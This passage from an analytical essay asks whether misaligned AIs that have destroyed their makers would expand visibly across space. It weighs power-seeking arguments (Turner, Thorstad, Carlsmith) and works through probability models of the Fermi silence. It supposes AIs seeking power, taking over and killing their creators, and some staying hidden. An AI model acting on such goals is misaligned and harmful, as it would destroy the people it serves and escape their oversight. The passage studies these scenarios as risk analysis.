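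Giving simpler goals more weight seems to favour expansion, because "as many paperclips as possible" is simpler than the same goal limited to one star and ending in a particular year. Specifying one of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars takes about 38 bits, and specifying one of the next ten billion years takes about 34. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, adding both limits would make the weight 2⁷² times smaller.

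But this compares the unlimited goal with only one of many limited goals. Ten billion possible final years give ten billion limited goals, each with roughly a ten-billionth of the unlimited goal's weight. Together they have about as much weight as the unlimited goal, apart from a reduction for the few bits needed to say that there is a limit at all.

Suppose that a goal can have a limit on place, on time, on amount, or on any combination of these, and that it takes *k* bits to say that each limit applies. The share of the total weight that goes to goals with no limit is then

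1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ)³

With *k* = 3 this is 70 per cent, and with *k* = 10 it is 99.7 per cent. Some limited goals, such as those with distant deadlines, would also lead to expansion. "Nearly all" is therefore about right if limits take many bits to add, but an exaggeration if they take only a few.

Limits might even make a goal simpler. An AI that wants something everywhere needs a concept of everywhere, whereas an AI that wants its reward signal to stay high only has to refer to one number. "Here" may also have a very short description if it means wherever the AI is. These lengths depend heavily on the programming language, and local goals are shorter in a language where "home" is a basic term. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 20, the switch can change the relative weight of two goals by a factor of a million.

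The number of outcomes matters less under this measure. Describing a goal in which the home outcome has swapped values with one of *n* others requires specifying which one, and this takes about log₂ *n* bits. Each swapped goal therefore has about 1/*n* the weight of the unswapped goal, and all *n* together weigh no more than about one unswapped goal. So Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't show that goals favoring expansion have an overwhelming majority of the weight, however many stars there are.

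Arguing that open-ended goals are common because they are simple can also be circular. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that people sometimes call a group of goals simple because it takes little work to narrow down to it from the whole space of goals. Anyone who calls open-ended goals simple in this sense has already assumed that they fill much of the space. The claim that simpler goals are more likely is informative only if we have a separate way to measure simplicity.

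### What developers reward

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can learn little about what an actual agent might have wanted by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, he would favour crime under most shufflings, but he is no more likely to be a criminal, because that depends on how he came to have his values.

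For an AI, this suggests weighting each goal by how often training would produce it. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shufflings of a reward function are much more likely than others, though it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Evidence from current systems doesn't settle which goals training favours.

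The AIs that matter here are unusual because they have already destroyed their makers. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead an AI to do this. It might give far too little weight to the harm it does to people (catastrophic underweighting), or it might value some other goal so much that the gain outweighs the harm (rapid swamping). He doubts that training would produce either, because systems trained on a very wide range of human writing understand people's intentions quite well. If he is right, fewer AIs would destroy their makers, but we still wouldn't know what those few would do afterwards.

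The share of misaligned AIs that expand into space may depend on which kind of misalignment is more common. An AI that gives too little weight to people could kill them all to finish a small, quick task and then stop, while an AI whose other goal is large enough to outweigh humanity is more likely to have a use for other stars.

AIs with open-ended goals have more reason to attempt a takeover, so they should be more common among the AIs that succeed than among misaligned AIs in general. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of misaligned AIs have open-ended goals, and that half of these take over, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 misaligned AIs, 50 with open-ended goals and 99 with limited goals would then take over, so about a third of the successful AIs would have open-ended goals.

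Developers on other planets might also reward quite different things. A training measure based on human companies may be a poor guide to what they reward, unless every civilization that builds AI builds it for similar kinds of work.

### What spreads

Selection makes expanding AIs more common if we count the stars they control rather than the AIs themselves. An AI that stays at home controls one star forever, while one that spreads may come to control billions. If only one AI in a thousand expands, but it takes a billion stars, then expanding AIs hold 99.9999 per cent of the stars that AIs control.

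A selection measure weights goals by how many stars or agents end up serving them. It is the right measure for guessing what an AI that arrived here from elsewhere would want, but not for predicting what a newly built AI will do, because selection has not yet had time to act on the new AI.

Selection can also act among the copies of a single AI. Suppose an AI sends out a hundred copies with orders not to expand further, and one of them loses the order through an error. If that copy passes the error on to its own copies, they may eventually outnumber all the rest. An AI that meant to expand only a little could therefore cause a much larger expansion than it wanted.

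Selection favours AIs that spread, but spreading is not always visible. If hunters destroy whoever they notice, the AIs that survive to spread will be the ones that stay hidden. Without hunters, selection does not favour hiding, and colonists that use more of each star may be able to launch more or faster probes. Since people could evolve only where no expanding AI had arrived first, we should also expect fewer expanding AIs near us than average.

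### How large a share the visibility objection needs

People who worry about AI risk usually need only a modest probability to make their case. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The visibility objection can often succeed with a far lower probability, because one visible AI is enough to break the silence.

Suppose that *N* misaligned AIs have arisen early enough, and near enough, for us to see the results by now. If each one independently expands visibly with probability *q*, the chance that we see nothing is

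(1 − *q*)ᴺ

With *N* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.5 per cent, the chance of silence is about 0.7 per cent, so silence would be very surprising. A *q* of 0.5 per cent could mean that half of all misaligned AIs expand but only one in a hundred of those does so visibly.

The table shows how large *q* has to be for the chance of silence to fall to 5 per cent.

| Number of AIs (*N*) | Share that must expand visibly (*q*) |
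|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The claim that nearly all misaligned AIs would expand is therefore necessary only if there are very few of them. If there are a thousand, it is enough for three in a thousand to expand visibly.

*N* depends partly on the goals themselves, since AIs that want everything in reach could have arrived from other galaxies, while impatient ones would mostly stay in their own. AI can be the main explanation for the silence only if *N* is large. If only two or three civilizations ever built AI, the main reason for the silence is that civilizations are rare. If AI has ended a thousand civilizations, it has left a thousand AIs behind. For silence to be at least 50% likely, each of those AIs must have less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being the kind that expands visibly.

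The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the AIs decide independently. They all face the same physics, and they might reach the same conclusion about it. Space travel might be harder than it looks for everyone, or every superintelligence might find the same good reason to hide. Let *c* be the probability that some common cause of this kind keeps all of them from expanding visibly. The chance of silence is then

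*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)ᴺ

where *q* is now the share that expands visibly when there is no common cause. With *c* = 10 per cent, *N* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.5 per cent, silence has a probability of about 10.6 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. It can't fall below 10 per cent however many AIs there are, even if *q* is 100 per cent. So when AIs' choices are correlated, it isn't enough to show that nearly all of them would probably expand. One also has to show that they wouldn't all stay quiet for the same reason.

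Not knowing *q* has a similar effect, because a mistake about *q* is a mistake about every AI at once. Suppose that someone considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of silence from *N* AIs is then 1/(*N* + 1), or about 0.1 per cent for a thousand of them. Suppose instead that they allow values down to one in a billion and consider each power of ten equally likely, so that *q* is as likely to lie between one in a billion and one in a hundred million as between a tenth and 1. The chance of silence from a thousand AIs is then about 64 per cent. The answers differ because silence from a thousand AIs is likely only if *q* is below about one in a thousand, and that range has a thousandth of the probability under the first assumption but two thirds under the second.
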